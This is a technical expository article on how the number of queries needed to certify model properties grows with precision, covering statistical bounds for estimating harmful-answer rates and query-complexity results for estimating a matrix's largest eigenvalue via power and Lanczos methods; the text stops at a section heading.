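# How the cost of certifying model properties grows with the precision demanded

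## What it means to certify a property of a model to a stated precision

Certifying a property of a machine-learning model means showing that a number describing the model is below (or above) a stated threshold, with a guarantee that this is true. The number may be the rate at which a chatbot produces harmful answers, the amount a classifier's output can shift when its input changes slightly, or the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The guarantee may be absolute, as with a mathematical proof, or allow a small chance of error, as with an opinion poll. The statement and its guarantee together form a certificate. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a customer or the developer, needs more model calls, labelled examples or computing time as the threshold gets tighter. Statisticians, complexity theorists and researchers in formal verification have studied how fast these requirements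 grow, often for objects much simpler than a neural network.

An auditor can test the claim that a language model gives harmful answers less than once in 1,000 requests by sending it prompts and counting the harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model which fails exactly once in 1,000 requests would give no harmful answers on a test of that size 59% of the time. A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore weak support for the claim. The number of prompts needed depends on the quantity in the claim, the auditor's access to the model, the precision, and the chance of error the auditor will tolerate.

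### What fixes the cost

A failure rate, written p, depends on the distribution of inputs and the rule for what counts as a failure. Changing either can change p even when the model stays the same, a point Kaur makes about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow, whose owner lives where it snows all the time. The test bounds the failure rate on roads like those in the data, but applying that bound to the owner's roads requires an assumption that links the two.

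Even with the inputs fixed, some quantities are harder to certify precisely than others. According to Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, the smallest difference in accuracy that the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark can resolve is about 0.006, for a model that gets 16% of them wrong. For calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, the figure is about 0.028, nearly five times as large.

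The auditor's access determines what counts as one query, such as a single model call or a single multiplication by a hidden matrix. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees the weights and internal activations. Srivastava also distinguishes a passive evaluator, who draws requests at random from a fixed distribution, from an adaptive one, who chooses each request based on earlier answers.

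The precision, ε, is the largest error the auditor will accept in the certified number, so a smaller ε is a stricter demand. The failure probability, δ, is the chance that an unrepresentative sample makes the certificate wrong, and 1 − δ is the confidence. If an auditor reports with 99% confidence that a model refuses 40% of requests, give or take five percentage points, then ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

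When a claim concerns a threshold, ε must be smaller than the margin, which is the distance between the true value and the threshold. If the threshold is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a model that fails once in 2,000 requests meets it with a margin of 0.0005. A model with a true failure rate of 0.0009 also meets it, but with a margin of only 0.0001. The auditor does not know in advance which of these models they are testing.

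### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to send n independent requests and report the observed fraction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that this fraction misses the true rate by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting that expression equal to δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

or 1,060 queries for the refusal example. This is an upper bound on the cost of the problem: it exhibits a method and a number of queries that suffice. A query lower bound is a theorem that no method of a given kind can succeed with fewer than some number of queries, and only a theorem of that sort rules out a cleverer auditor with a smaller bill.

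Both kinds of bound are usually written in asymptotic notation, in which O(f) means at most a constant multiple of f once the required precision is fine enough, Ω(f) means at least a constant multiple, and Θ(f) means both. The notation describes growth and omits the constant factor, so a query count of Θ(1/ε²) quadruples whenever ε halves, whether it started at ten or ten thousand.

### The two-hypothesis argument

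Most of the lower bounds in this area rely on pairs of models that differ in the property but give nearly the same answers. An auditor with few queries cannot tell two such models apart, and so cannot safely certify either.

Suppose model A has the property and model B lacks it. The auditor ends up with a transcript, the list of queries and answers. Let P be the probability distribution of transcripts when the model is A, and Q the distribution when it is B. Any procedure for deciding whether to certify the model defines a set S of transcripts that lead to a certificate. For the procedure to be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases, P(S) must be at least 1 − δ and Q(S) at most δ, so P(S) − Q(S) must be at least 1 − 2δ. The largest such difference over all sets of transcripts is the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q. If TV is less than 1 − 2δ, no procedure can meet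 this requirement. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the procedure, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) remarks that an argument of this form covers all decision rules at once.

What remains is to work out how TV grows with the number of queries. Directly that is awkward, and the usual route goes through the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

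The logarithm measures how strongly the outcome x favours P over Q, and the sum averages that evidence over the outcomes that P produces. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, since KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) can differ, but it is additive over independent queries, so n queries carry n times the divergence of one. *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* (2026) uses the standard extension to adaptive queries, which bounds the divergence of every query the auditor could ask, given any history, and then adds the bounds. If no query can contribute more than k, then n queries contribute at most nk.

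An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber connects the two measures: TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). Putting in the requirement that TV be at least 1 − 2δ and rearranging gives

n ≥ (1/k) · ln( 1 / (4δ(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose model A produces some behaviour with probability ½ − ε and model B with probability ½ + ε. Any method that estimates a rate to within less than ε can tell the two apart, so estimating is at least as hard as distinguishing them. Each query is like tossing a biased coin, and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the divergence for one toss as 2ε·ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)), or about 8ε² when ε is small. The number of queries is then at least about ln(1/(4δ))/(8ε²). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, every method needs at least 161 queries, while the simple average needs at most 1,060. The two bounds differ by a constant factor of six or seven but grow at the same rate, so the number of queries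 needed to estimate a mid-range rate is Θ(log(1/δ)/ε²).

The factor log(1/δ) comes from using Bretagnolle and Huber's inequality instead of the better-known Pinsker inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) applies Pinsker's inequality to a nearly identical problem, distinguishing a fair coin from one with bias ε. Since TV never exceeds 1, the inequality gives no information once the KL divergence exceeds 2. It therefore yields only Ω(1/ε²), however small δ becomes.

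Lower bounds of this type are worst-case statements that rest on one hard pair of models, so other models may be easier to audit. They also hold only for the kind of access they assume. Two models with nearly the same answers can have quite different weights, so P and Q are different distributions for an auditor who reads the weights.

### Detecting a rare failure

Certifying the 1-in-1,000 claim takes fewer queries than Hoeffding's formula gives, because the formula allows for the worst case, a rate near one half, and rare events need fewer queries. For an estimate with ε = 0.001 at 99% confidence, the formula gives over two and a half million.

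Suppose model A never fails, model B fails on a random request with probability p, and the two are otherwise identical. An auditor sends n random requests. A's transcript is always clean, so a procedure that certifies A with probability at least 1 − δ must accept a clean transcript with at least that probability. B produces a clean transcript with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so keeping the chance of wrongly certifying B to at most δ requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ/(1 − δ). At p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that takes at least 2,943 requests, however the auditor analyzes the answers. The obvious method, certifying the model if no failure occurs, needs about ln(1/δ)/p requests. Srivastava calculates this as 2,996 for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%, so any other method could save very few requests.

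The number of queries needed grows as 1/p rather than 1/p² because A never fails, so a single failure rules it out. By contrast, no single toss can distinguish two coins whose probabilities of heads are mid-range and differ by p. In terms of divergence, each query that separates a rate of zero from a rate of p contributes about p, whereas each toss of a mid-range coin contributes only a constant multiple of p².

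Choosing requests adaptively, based on earlier answers, does not help in the worst case. Srivastava uses a random hash function to scatter the inputs that trigger the failure, so every new request has the same probability p of hitting one. The probability that n requests hit a trigger is then at most np, however the auditor chooses them. Failures in real models may instead cluster around a topic or a phrasing, in which case an adaptive search may find them much sooner. Kaur regards the scaling of adaptive search for rare harms as an open question.

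Detection takes few queries only because it requires little precision. For small rates, Wang gives the divergence per query between p and a rate ε away as roughly ε²/p, so measuring a rare rate to precision ε takes on the order of p·log(1/δ)/ε² queries. This matches the number needed for detection when ε is as large as p, and is a hundred times larger when ε is a tenth of p. Measuring a rate of 0.001 to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes about 384,000 queries by the usual normal approximation.

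A model with a true rate of 0.0009 shows why an auditor might need that. It satisfies the claim, yet it would produce at least one harmful answer in 2,996 requests about 93% of the time and so fail the zero-failure test. Comparing models presents the same difficulty. Kaur finds that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, but that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

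The formulas also show where extra strictness is expensive. The table applies Hoeffding's formula to estimation and ln(1/δ)/p to detection.

| Task | Starting point, δ = 1% | Number ten times tighter, δ = 1% | Same number, δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a mid-range rate | 1,060 (ε = 0.05) | 105,967 (ε = 0.005) | 1,981 |
| Detect failures at rate p | 4,606 (p = 0.001) | 46,052 (p = 0.0001) | 9,211 |

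Tightening ε tenfold multiplies the number of queries estimation needs by 100. Cutting the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% only roughly doubles the number of queries, because ln(10,000) is twice ln(100). For estimation, the increase is slightly less than double because of the 2 inside Hoeffding's logarithm. Each further batch of queries multiplies the chance of a misleading sample by a constant below one, while the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. An auditor with money to spare can therefore nearly always afford more confidence, but may not be able to afford more decimal places.

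### Witnesses and upper limits

Proving that a quantity is "at least this large" is often much easier than proving that it is "at most this large", because a single object, called a witness, can prove an "at least" claim. If a small change to one input moves a classifier's output by 3 units, that input proves that the largest possible movement is at least 3. Similarly, a vector that a symmetric matrix stretches by some factor proves that the matrix has an eigenvalue at least that large in absolute value. Anyone can check a witness, regardless of how the auditor found it.

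Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply this to the abilities of AI systems. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure may only mean that the model lacked the right prompt, tools or further training. They cite tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. With different supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several, so the 5% was a valid lower limit on its ability but far too low as an upper limit.

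A witness proves less about a rate than about a maximum. One harmful answer shows that the rate p is above zero, but not that it exceeds 0.001. Kaur computes that exactly one harmful answer in 520 prompts is only about 1.5 times as probable at a rate of 0.001 as at 0.0005. To show that a rate is at least a given value, the auditor has to count failures in a random sample, just as for an upper limit.

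An upper limit can come from a statistical or a structural argument. A statistical argument uses random sampling. If n requests produce no failures, for example, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). Such a limit applies to the distribution the auditor sampled from and has a chance δ of being wrong. Sampling is also a poor way to bound a maximum, since it may almost never reach the worst input. A structural argument starts from the model's weights or architecture and derives a limit that holds for every input in some set. A structural method is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it never certifies a false claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a method that always returns an enormous upper limit is sound. The work is in lowering the limit until it is close to the largest value that any witness has reached.

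## Estimating the largest eigenvalue of a matrix from matrix-vector products

An auditor needs a hundred times as many queries to estimate a mid-range failure rate ten times more precisely. The same gain in precision for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix takes only about three times as many queries, because the number needed grows as 1/√ε. A theorem rules out any method with a slower growth rate, so this is a rare case in which the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries a certificate needs nearly match. The same methods can measure how sharply a trained network's loss curves, as a later section describes.

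### The task

A d × d matrix M turns a vector v, a list of d numbers, into another vector Mv. If M is symmetric (a mirror image of itself across the diagonal), there are d perpendicular directions along which M only stretches or shrinks vectors. These directions are the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d, and the stretching factors are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The auditor wants to know λ₁ to within ε.

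In *The gradient complexity of linear regression*, Braverman, Hazan and colleagues (2021) give the auditor access to M only through matrix-vector products. In each query, the auditor chooses a vector v and receives the exact product Mv. The auditor may use random numbers and may choose each vector based on earlier answers. The cost is the number of queries, T, that the auditor makes before giving an estimate λ̂.

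This kind of access suits very large matrices. With d = 10⁶, a matrix has 10¹² entries, which take up about eight terabytes at double precision, yet a program can often compute Mv without storing M. An auditor never needs more than d queries, because multiplying M by the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere returns column j, so d queries recover the whole matrix. The question is how far below d the number of queries can go.

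To keep the formulas simple, suppose that M has no negative eigenvalues and is scaled so that λ₁ is about 1, which makes ε a fraction of λ₁. The Lanczos results below also hold for other symmetric matrices if ε is measured as a fraction of the distance between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

### The power method

Both standard methods rely on the Rayleigh quotient of a vector,

R(v) = vᵀMv / vᵀv,

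where vᵀw means the sum of the products of matching entries of v and w. If v has component cᵢ along the eigenvector uᵢ, then R(v) = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ². The Rayleigh quotient is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it can never exceed λ₁. The auditor can compute it from a single product, and it is close to λ₁ when most of the weight lies on eigenvalues near the top.

The power method starts from a random vector b and repeatedly multiplies it by M. After k products the auditor has Mᵏb, whose component along the eigenvector uᵢ is λᵢᵏ times that of b, so the directions with the largest eigenvalues dominate as k grows. The auditor then uses one more product to compute the Rayleigh quotient of Mᵏb, which is the estimate of the largest eigenvalue.

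We can estimate the number of products needed by setting λ₁ = 1. Eigenvalues within ε of 1 lower the average by at most ε. After k products, the weight on an eigenvalue of 1 − ε or less has been multiplied by at most (1 − ε)²ᵏ, or about e^(−2kε). A random start gives all d directions roughly equal weight, and nearly d of them may have eigenvalues this small, with only one near 1. Their combined weight relative to that one is then about d·e^(−2kε), which falls to 1 when k is about ln d/(2ε). For d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, that is about 690 products. A more careful analysis changes the constant but not the growth rate, log d/ε.

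This argument does not depend on the distance between λ₁ and λ₂. O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979) show in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix* that the Rayleigh quotient is often accurate after very few steps, even when the vector converges slowly. Finding the eigenvector is harder. Del Corso proves in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start* that any error bound for the power method's vector must depend on the ratio between the two largest eigenvalues.

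### The Lanczos method

The power method bases its estimate on the last vector alone. The Lanczos method, which dates from the late 1940s, uses the whole sequence b, Mb, M²b and so on. Urschel (2020), in *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*, gives the steps:

1. Scale the random vector b to length 1 and call it q₁.
2. Query the product Mqᵢ, and record αᵢ = qᵢᵀMqᵢ.
3. Subtract from Mqᵢ its components along qᵢ and qᵢ₋₁. Record the length of the remainder as βᵢ, then scale the remainder to length 1 to get qᵢ₊₁.
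4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been m products. Put the α's on the diagonal of an m × m matrix, the β's next to the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and compute the largest eigenvalue of this small matrix.

The Lanczos estimate is the largest Rayleigh quotient of any linear combination of b, Mb, …, Mᵐ⁻¹b. These combinations form the Krylov subspace. The power method's vector is one of them, so the Lanczos estimate is at least as good for the same number of products. The extra work is slight because m is usually far smaller than d.

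### Why polynomials produce the square root

Every vector in the Krylov subspace has the form p(M)b, where p is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. Its component along uᵢ is p(λᵢ) times bᵢ, the component of b. With the eigenvalues scaled to run from 0 to 1, Urschel writes the error of the Lanczos method as

error = min over p of [ Σ bᵢ² p(λᵢ)² (1 − λᵢ) ] / [ Σ bᵢ² p(λᵢ)² ].

The Lanczos method finds the best polynomial without knowing the eigenvalues, so any single polynomial that equals 1 at the top eigenvalue and is small everywhere from 0 to 1 − ε gives a bound on the error.

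The power method amounts to choosing p(x) = xᵏ, which is much smaller than necessary at some points and still large near 1. At degree 20, it is about a millionth at x = 0.5 but 0.82 at x = 0.99. Chebyshev polynomials can keep values small more evenly across the interval. They stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and, among polynomials of the same degree with that property, grow fastest outside it. Stretching the degree-20 Chebyshev polynomial so that this interval becomes 0 to 0.99, and rescaling it to equal 1 at x = 1, gives a polynomial whose absolute value is at most 0.037 from 0 to 0.99.

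The square root comes from the shape of these polynomials at the edge of the interval. Inside the interval, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k is cos(kθ), where x = cos θ. Near x = 1, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so a distance ε from the edge corresponds to an angle of about √(2ε). Past the edge, the cosine becomes a hyperbolic cosine, which grows exponentially in k times a quantity of that same order. Tropp (2021), in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues*, uses an inequality that makes this precise. The stretched polynomial at x = 1 is at least

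½ · [ (1 + √ε) / (1 − √ε) ]ᵏ ≈ ½ · e^(2k√ε)

times its largest size between 0 and 1 − ε. Squaring this to get weights, and allowing for d harmful components, gives a combined weight of 4d·e^(−4k√ε). It falls to 1 when k is about ln(4d)/(4√ε), or 38 products in the example where the power method needs 690. The growth rate is log d/√ε.

A method that uses only polynomials in M and a single random starting vector cannot improve on 1/√ε, because no polynomial of the same degree grows faster. An auditor might try to do better by querying other kinds of vectors.

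### A lower bound for every method

Theorem 2.1 of Braverman and colleagues rules this out. For every β between 0 and 1 there is a number d₀(β) with the following property. For every dimension d ≥ d₀(β) and every whole number s from d₀(β) to d, there is a distribution over symmetric d × d matrices, with no negative eigenvalues and at most s² nonzero entries, such that any algorithm making at most (1 − β)s queries satisfies

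Pr[ |λ̂ − λ₁(M)| ≥ 1/(20s²) ] ≥ Ω(√β).

The probability is over both the choice of M and the algorithm's own random numbers, and the algorithm may be adaptive. The constant hidden in Ω(√β) doesn't depend on s or d. Every matrix in the distribution has a largest eigenvalue that is at most 1 and differs from 1 by at most a constant multiple of 1/s². An auditor who knows the distribution could therefore output λ̂ = 1 without making any queries and have an error of order 1/s². The theorem shows that improving on this guess by a constant factor takes nearly s queries.

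The 1/√ε law follows from choosing s to suit the precision. Setting 1/(20s²) equal to ε gives

s = 1/√(20ε) ≈ 0.22/√ε.

When β = ½, any method that uses at most 0.11/√ε products has an error of at least ε with at least constant probability.

The theorem requires s ≤ d, so this choice works only when ε is at least 1/(20d²). An auditor who wants a smaller error needs at least as many products as for an error of 1/(20d²), and setting s = d shows that this number is close to d. With d products, the auditor can always recover the whole matrix. The number of products needed therefore grows as 1/√ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, until it reaches about d, and stays there however small ε becomes.

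The ceiling applies to the number of queries, and computing time can scale differently. If M has few zeros, each product takes about d² operations, so d products take about d³. Braverman and colleagues point out that algorithms based on matrix inversion need only about d^2.37 operations, but these algorithms must read the entries of M.

### What remains unknown after T queries

The hard matrices in the proof come from the Wishart distribution. Let W = XXᵀ, where X is an s × s matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/s. For large s, the eigenvalues of W run from nearly 0 to about 4. Let M = I − W/5, where I is the identity matrix, with rows and columns of zeros added if d is larger than s. The eigenvalues of M almost always lie between 0 and 1, and the largest is 1 − λ_min(W)/5, where λ_min(W) is the smallest eigenvalue of W. Estimating the largest eigenvalue of M to within 1/(20s²)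 is therefore the same task as estimating λ_min(W) to within 1/(4s²).

That smallest eigenvalue is z/s², where z is random and of order 1. Integrating the limiting density that Braverman and colleagues quote shows that, for large s, z exceeds x with probability e^(−(x/2 + √x)). So z is above ¾ about 29% of the time and below ¼ about 46% of the time. An auditor who has made no queries cannot know which range z is in.

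Suppose the auditor has made T queries. We can assume that the query vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, since the answers to any other set can be computed from the answers to such a set. Rotate the coordinates so that the queries lie along the first T axes. From the answers, the auditor learns the first T rows and columns of W. The remaining (s − T) × (s − T) corner is the sum of a part the auditor also learns and a part, W̃, that stays unknown. Given the answers, W̃ still has the distribution of a Wishart matrix of size s − T, up to a known scale factor, because the components of a Gaussian vector along perpendicular directions are independent, so measuring X in some directions gives no information about the others.

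The hidden part also limits the answer, because λ_min(W) ≤ λ_min(W̃). The unit vector that attains the smallest eigenvalue of W̃ can be extended with T further entries, chosen so that the known parts of W cancel. The extended vector z satisfies zᵀWz = λ_min(W̃) and has length at least 1. Its Rayleigh quotient, which is at least λ_min(W), is therefore at most λ_min(W̃).

Any estimate the auditor gives now risks being wrong. An estimate of λ_min(W) above 1/(2s²) is off by at least 1/(4s²) whenever λ_min(W̃) falls below 1/(4s²), and the auditor has no information about whether it does. An auditor who usually gives estimates below 1/(2s²) will be wrong in most of the cases where the true value is above 3/(4s²). Combining these two risks with the limiting probabilities above gives a failure probability of at least 7% for any method that stops at s/2 products. At 0.99s products, the bound is still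 about 1.4%, so in the limit of large s, 99% confidence requires more than 0.99s products. The bound weakens as T approaches s because a small Wishart matrix is less likely to have such a low eigenvalue, which produces the factor √β in the theorem.

The proof resembles the two-hypothesis argument, but instead of models A and B, the two cases are that the smallest eigenvalue is high or that it is low. Unlike that argument, it doesn't need to add up the evidence from each query, because it describes exactly what is still unknown after all the queries.

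### The eigengap and the factor log d

The Wishart argument gives 1/√ε, while the Lanczos method needs log d/√ε. Earlier work explains the extra factor. It concerns the eigengap,

gap(M) = (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁,

the relative distance between the two largest eigenvalues. If the gap is larger than ε, a good polynomial only has to be small from 0 to 1 − gap, and every further 1/√gap products reduce the error by a constant factor. The Lanczos method then needs on the order of log(d/ε)/√gap products and the power method log(d/ε)/gap, so extra digits of precision are cheap.

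Tropp shows both regimes in experiments on 1,000 × 1,000 random matrices. With a gap of about 0.0073, the average error first fell roughly as the inverse square of the number of steps, in line with the 1/√ε law. Once the error reached about 10⁻³, below the gap, it fell exponentially or faster. An auditor usually can't count on this second phase, because the gap is as unknown as λ₁. The gap can also be tiny. For Urschel's example of a discretized Laplacian, a matrix from physics, the standard gap-based estimate gives no useful limit on the error after any practical number of steps.

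Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht (2017), in *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity*, proved that the number of products needed depends on the dimension d even in the easy case, where λ₁ is many times larger than every other eigenvalue. Any adaptive, randomized method still needs on the order of log d products to find a vector whose Rayleigh quotient is close to λ₁. They also studied the problem an auditor would face in checking λ₁ against a threshold. For random matrices whose largest eigenvalue is either about 2 or above some clearly larger value λ, telling the two cases apart takes on the order of log d/log λ products.

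According to the same paper, a method needs both randomness and adaptivity to use so few queries. A method without random numbers needs d queries in the worst case, and a randomized method that fixes all its queries in advance needs a number proportional to d. Adaptivity makes a large difference with matrices because each answer Mv is a better next query than v was, whereas it didn't help in the search for failures scattered by a hash function.

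A year later, Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht (2018) extended their result to small gaps in *Tight Query Complexity Lower Bounds for PCA*. They proved that finding a vector whose Rayleigh quotient is within a fraction gap/12 of the largest eigenvalue requires on the order of log d/√gap products. Setting the gap to 12ε gives log d/√ε, which matches the Lanczos method. Their hard matrices consist of symmetric random noise plus a "spike", a single extra direction u of strength λ slightly above 1. The noise has eigenvalues up to about 2, and the spike produces one at about λ + 1/λ. For λ near 1 the resulting gap is about (λ − 1)²/2, so λ exceeds the critical strength of 1 by about √(2·gap).

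The authors then track how much of u lies within the span of the queries so far. This share starts at about 1/d, since a random vector has almost no overlap with any given direction. Each query can multiply it by at most 1 + O(√gap), so raising it to a constant takes about (log d)/√gap queries.

The result requires d to be at least polynomially large in 1/gap. According to Braverman and colleagues, it therefore cannot prove that more than roughly d^(1/3) matrix-vector products are needed, however fine the precision. Their own theorem covers the range from roughly d^(1/3) up to d, but its bound lacks the log d factor.

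| Result | Products | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017 | at least of order log d | coarse precision, large gap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018 | at least of order log d/√ε | d polynomially large in 1/ε |
| Braverman and colleagues | at least of order 1/√ε, up to about d | ε down to 1/(20d²) |
| Lanczos method | at most of order log d/√ε, and never more than d | any symmetric matrix, exact arithmetic |

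In 1992, Kuczyński and Woźniakowski suspected from numerical experiments that the factor log d was an artefact of their analysis. The question stayed open until the lower bounds showed that the factor is necessary in the worst case. An auditor can avoid it by knowing enough to choose a starting vector whose overlap with the top eigenvector doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices* (2026) proves that the Lanczos method then needs only on the order of 1/√ε steps. Tropp replaces d in the bounds with a measure of how many eigenvalues are large. If the eigenvalues fall off quickly, for example as 1, ½, ⅓, …, the dependence on d disappears.

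Bakshi and Narayanan (2023), in *Krylov Methods are (nearly) Optimal for Low-Rank Approximation*, prove a lower bound of log d/√ε for the closely related task of finding the best approximation to a matrix by a single direction. They place the eigenvalues of their hard matrix at the points where a Chebyshev polynomial peaks, so that no polynomial of lower degree can be small at all of them. They also use a result that helps explain why unusual queries help so little. If the eigenvectors of a matrix point in random directions, anyone can simulate k adaptive queries, with the right probabilities, from k random starting vectors and their products with M, M², …, Mᵏ. For sums of a function over all the eigenvalues, *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) similarly proves that functions hard to approximate with low-degree polynomials need many products.

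### The price of confidence

The Lanczos method can fail if the random starting vector happens to contain very little of u₁. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski bounded the chance of this for a start in a uniformly random direction. In the form that Urschel gives, their bound for m products is

Pr[ (λ₁ − λ̂)/λ₁ > ε ] ≤ 1.648 · √d · e^(−√ε(2m − 1)),

and it holds for every symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives a sufficient number of products:

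m = ½ + ln(1.648·√d/δ) / (2√ε).

The precision appears in the denominator, while δ appears only inside the logarithm. The table applies the formula to a matrix with d = 10⁶. The last column gives the rough estimate ln d/(2ε) for the power method, which doesn't account for δ.

| Precision ε | Lanczos, δ = 1% | Lanczos, δ = 0.01% | Power method, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 61 | 84 | 690 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 602 | 832 | 69,000 |
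| 10⁻⁶ | 6,007 | 8,310 | 6.9 million |

Making ε a hundred times smaller multiplies the number of Lanczos products by ten. Making δ a hundred times smaller adds only 38%, partly because the dimension already accounts for much of the logarithm. The term ln(1.648·√d) is 7.4, and each hundredfold reduction in δ adds 4.6 to the logarithm. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a failure probability of one in a trillion would take 1,753 products, less than three times the number needed at 1%.

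At ε = 10⁻⁶, the power method would need several times the million products that are enough to recover the whole matrix. The Lanczos formula exceeds a million products only when ε falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. At ε = 10⁻⁴, it gives 602 products, whereas Hoeffding's formula gives about 265 million queries to estimate a mid-range failure rate to within 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. The eigenvalue takes fewer queries because each product returns a million exact numbers, with no sampling noise to average out.

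The lower bound is well below these figures, although it agrees much better with the upper bound on the growth rate. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the Wishart argument gives s ≈ 224, so the large-s approximation puts the minimum for 99% confidence at about 220 products. The table's 6,007 is about 27 times as large. The missing factor of log d, about 14 here, probably explains some of the difference, but the theorem that contains it has unspecified constants and may not apply at this combination of d and ε.

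All of these counts assume exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding errors gradually make the vectors qᵢ less perpendicular, and Tropp explicitly restores their perpendicularity at every step in his experiments. For the related task of applying a function to a matrix, *Stability of the Lanczos Method* (2017) proves that nearly the same guarantees hold if the number of bits grows with the logarithms of the dimension, the norm of the matrix and the size of the function.

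### Certain lower limits and probable upper limits

For each vector v that the auditor has multiplied by M, the Rayleigh quotient R(v) is a lower bound on λ₁. A single vector with R(v) > L therefore refutes a developer's claim that λ₁ is at most L, and checking that vector takes one matrix-vector product.

Fewer than d queries cannot prove an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue with certainty. Suppose the auditor has queried fewer than d vectors, and let u be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all of them. For any number c, the matrix M + c·uuᵀ gives the same answers as M to those queries. A large enough c makes its largest eigenvalue exceed any limit the auditor might want to certify. Random queries can avoid this problem because the matrix is fixed before the auditor chooses them, and for any fixed matrix only a small fraction of starting vectors fail to reveal the top eigenvector.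 Whoever supplies the matrix must therefore not know the starting vector in advance.

Kuczyński and Woźniakowski's bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate λ̂ is at least (1 − ε)λ₁, so λ₁ is at most λ̂/(1 − ε). If 602 Lanczos products on a million-dimensional matrix return 2.5, then λ₁ is certainly at least 2.5 and, with 99% confidence, at most 2.50025. To certify that λ₁ ≤ L, this upper limit must be below L, so the number of products needed depends on the margin. A relative margin of 1% requires about 60 products, and a margin of 0.01% requires about 600.

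That limit allows for the worst possible matrix. van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst (1999), in *Computing probabilistic bounds for extreme eigenvalues of symmetric matrices*, show how to get one from the run itself. After k steps, the next Lanczos vector equals pₖ(M)q₁ for a polynomial pₖ that the recorded α's and β's determine. The vector has length 1, so its component along u₁ cannot exceed 1. If γ is the component of the starting vector along u₁, this means that

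|γ| · pₖ(λ₁) ≤ 1.

Because pₖ rises steeply beyond the current estimate, λ₁ cannot lie past the point where pₖ reaches 1/|γ|. The starting vector was random, so the auditor knows the distribution of γ but not its value. For d = 10⁶, |γ| is below 0.0000125 with a probability of about 1%. Substituting that value for |γ| gives an upper limit that holds with 99% confidence and requires no further products. Making δ a hundred times smaller requires substituting a value about a hundred times smaller, but the limit moves only a little because pₖ rises so fast. The paper also shows how to compute, after each step, how many more steps will be enough to reach a given precision.

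If |γ| is below the assumed value, the upper limit may be wrong, and the run may not reveal the error. One common check is the residual, the length of My − λ̂y for the vector y that attains the estimate. A small residual proves that some eigenvalue lies near λ̂, but van Dorsselaer and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue need not be the largest. Tropp observed such "misconvergence" in experiments where some runs settled on the second-largest eigenvalue for many steps before finding the largest.

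Starting from several random vectors at once makes this rarer and shorter. In Tropp's bound for matrices without a known gap, each additional 1/√ε steps divide the failure probability by e² ≈ 7 with one starting vector and by e⁶ ≈ 400 with three. But three starting vectors require three products per step, and a single vector gets the same reduction from the same number of additional products. The block version is therefore mainly useful on hardware that can multiply M by several vectors in about the time it takes for one.

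## How the cost changes with the kind of query and the quantity asked for

The number of matrix-vector products needed to find the largest eigenvalue grows as 1/√ε. The growth rate is different if the auditor can only look up single entries of the same matrix, has a quantum computer, or wants every eigenvalue or the solution of a linear system. Researchers also measure ε against a different scale in each setting. If the scale is loose enough, a computation that grows as 1/ε⁴ can take far less work than one that grows as 1/√ε.

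### Reading single entries

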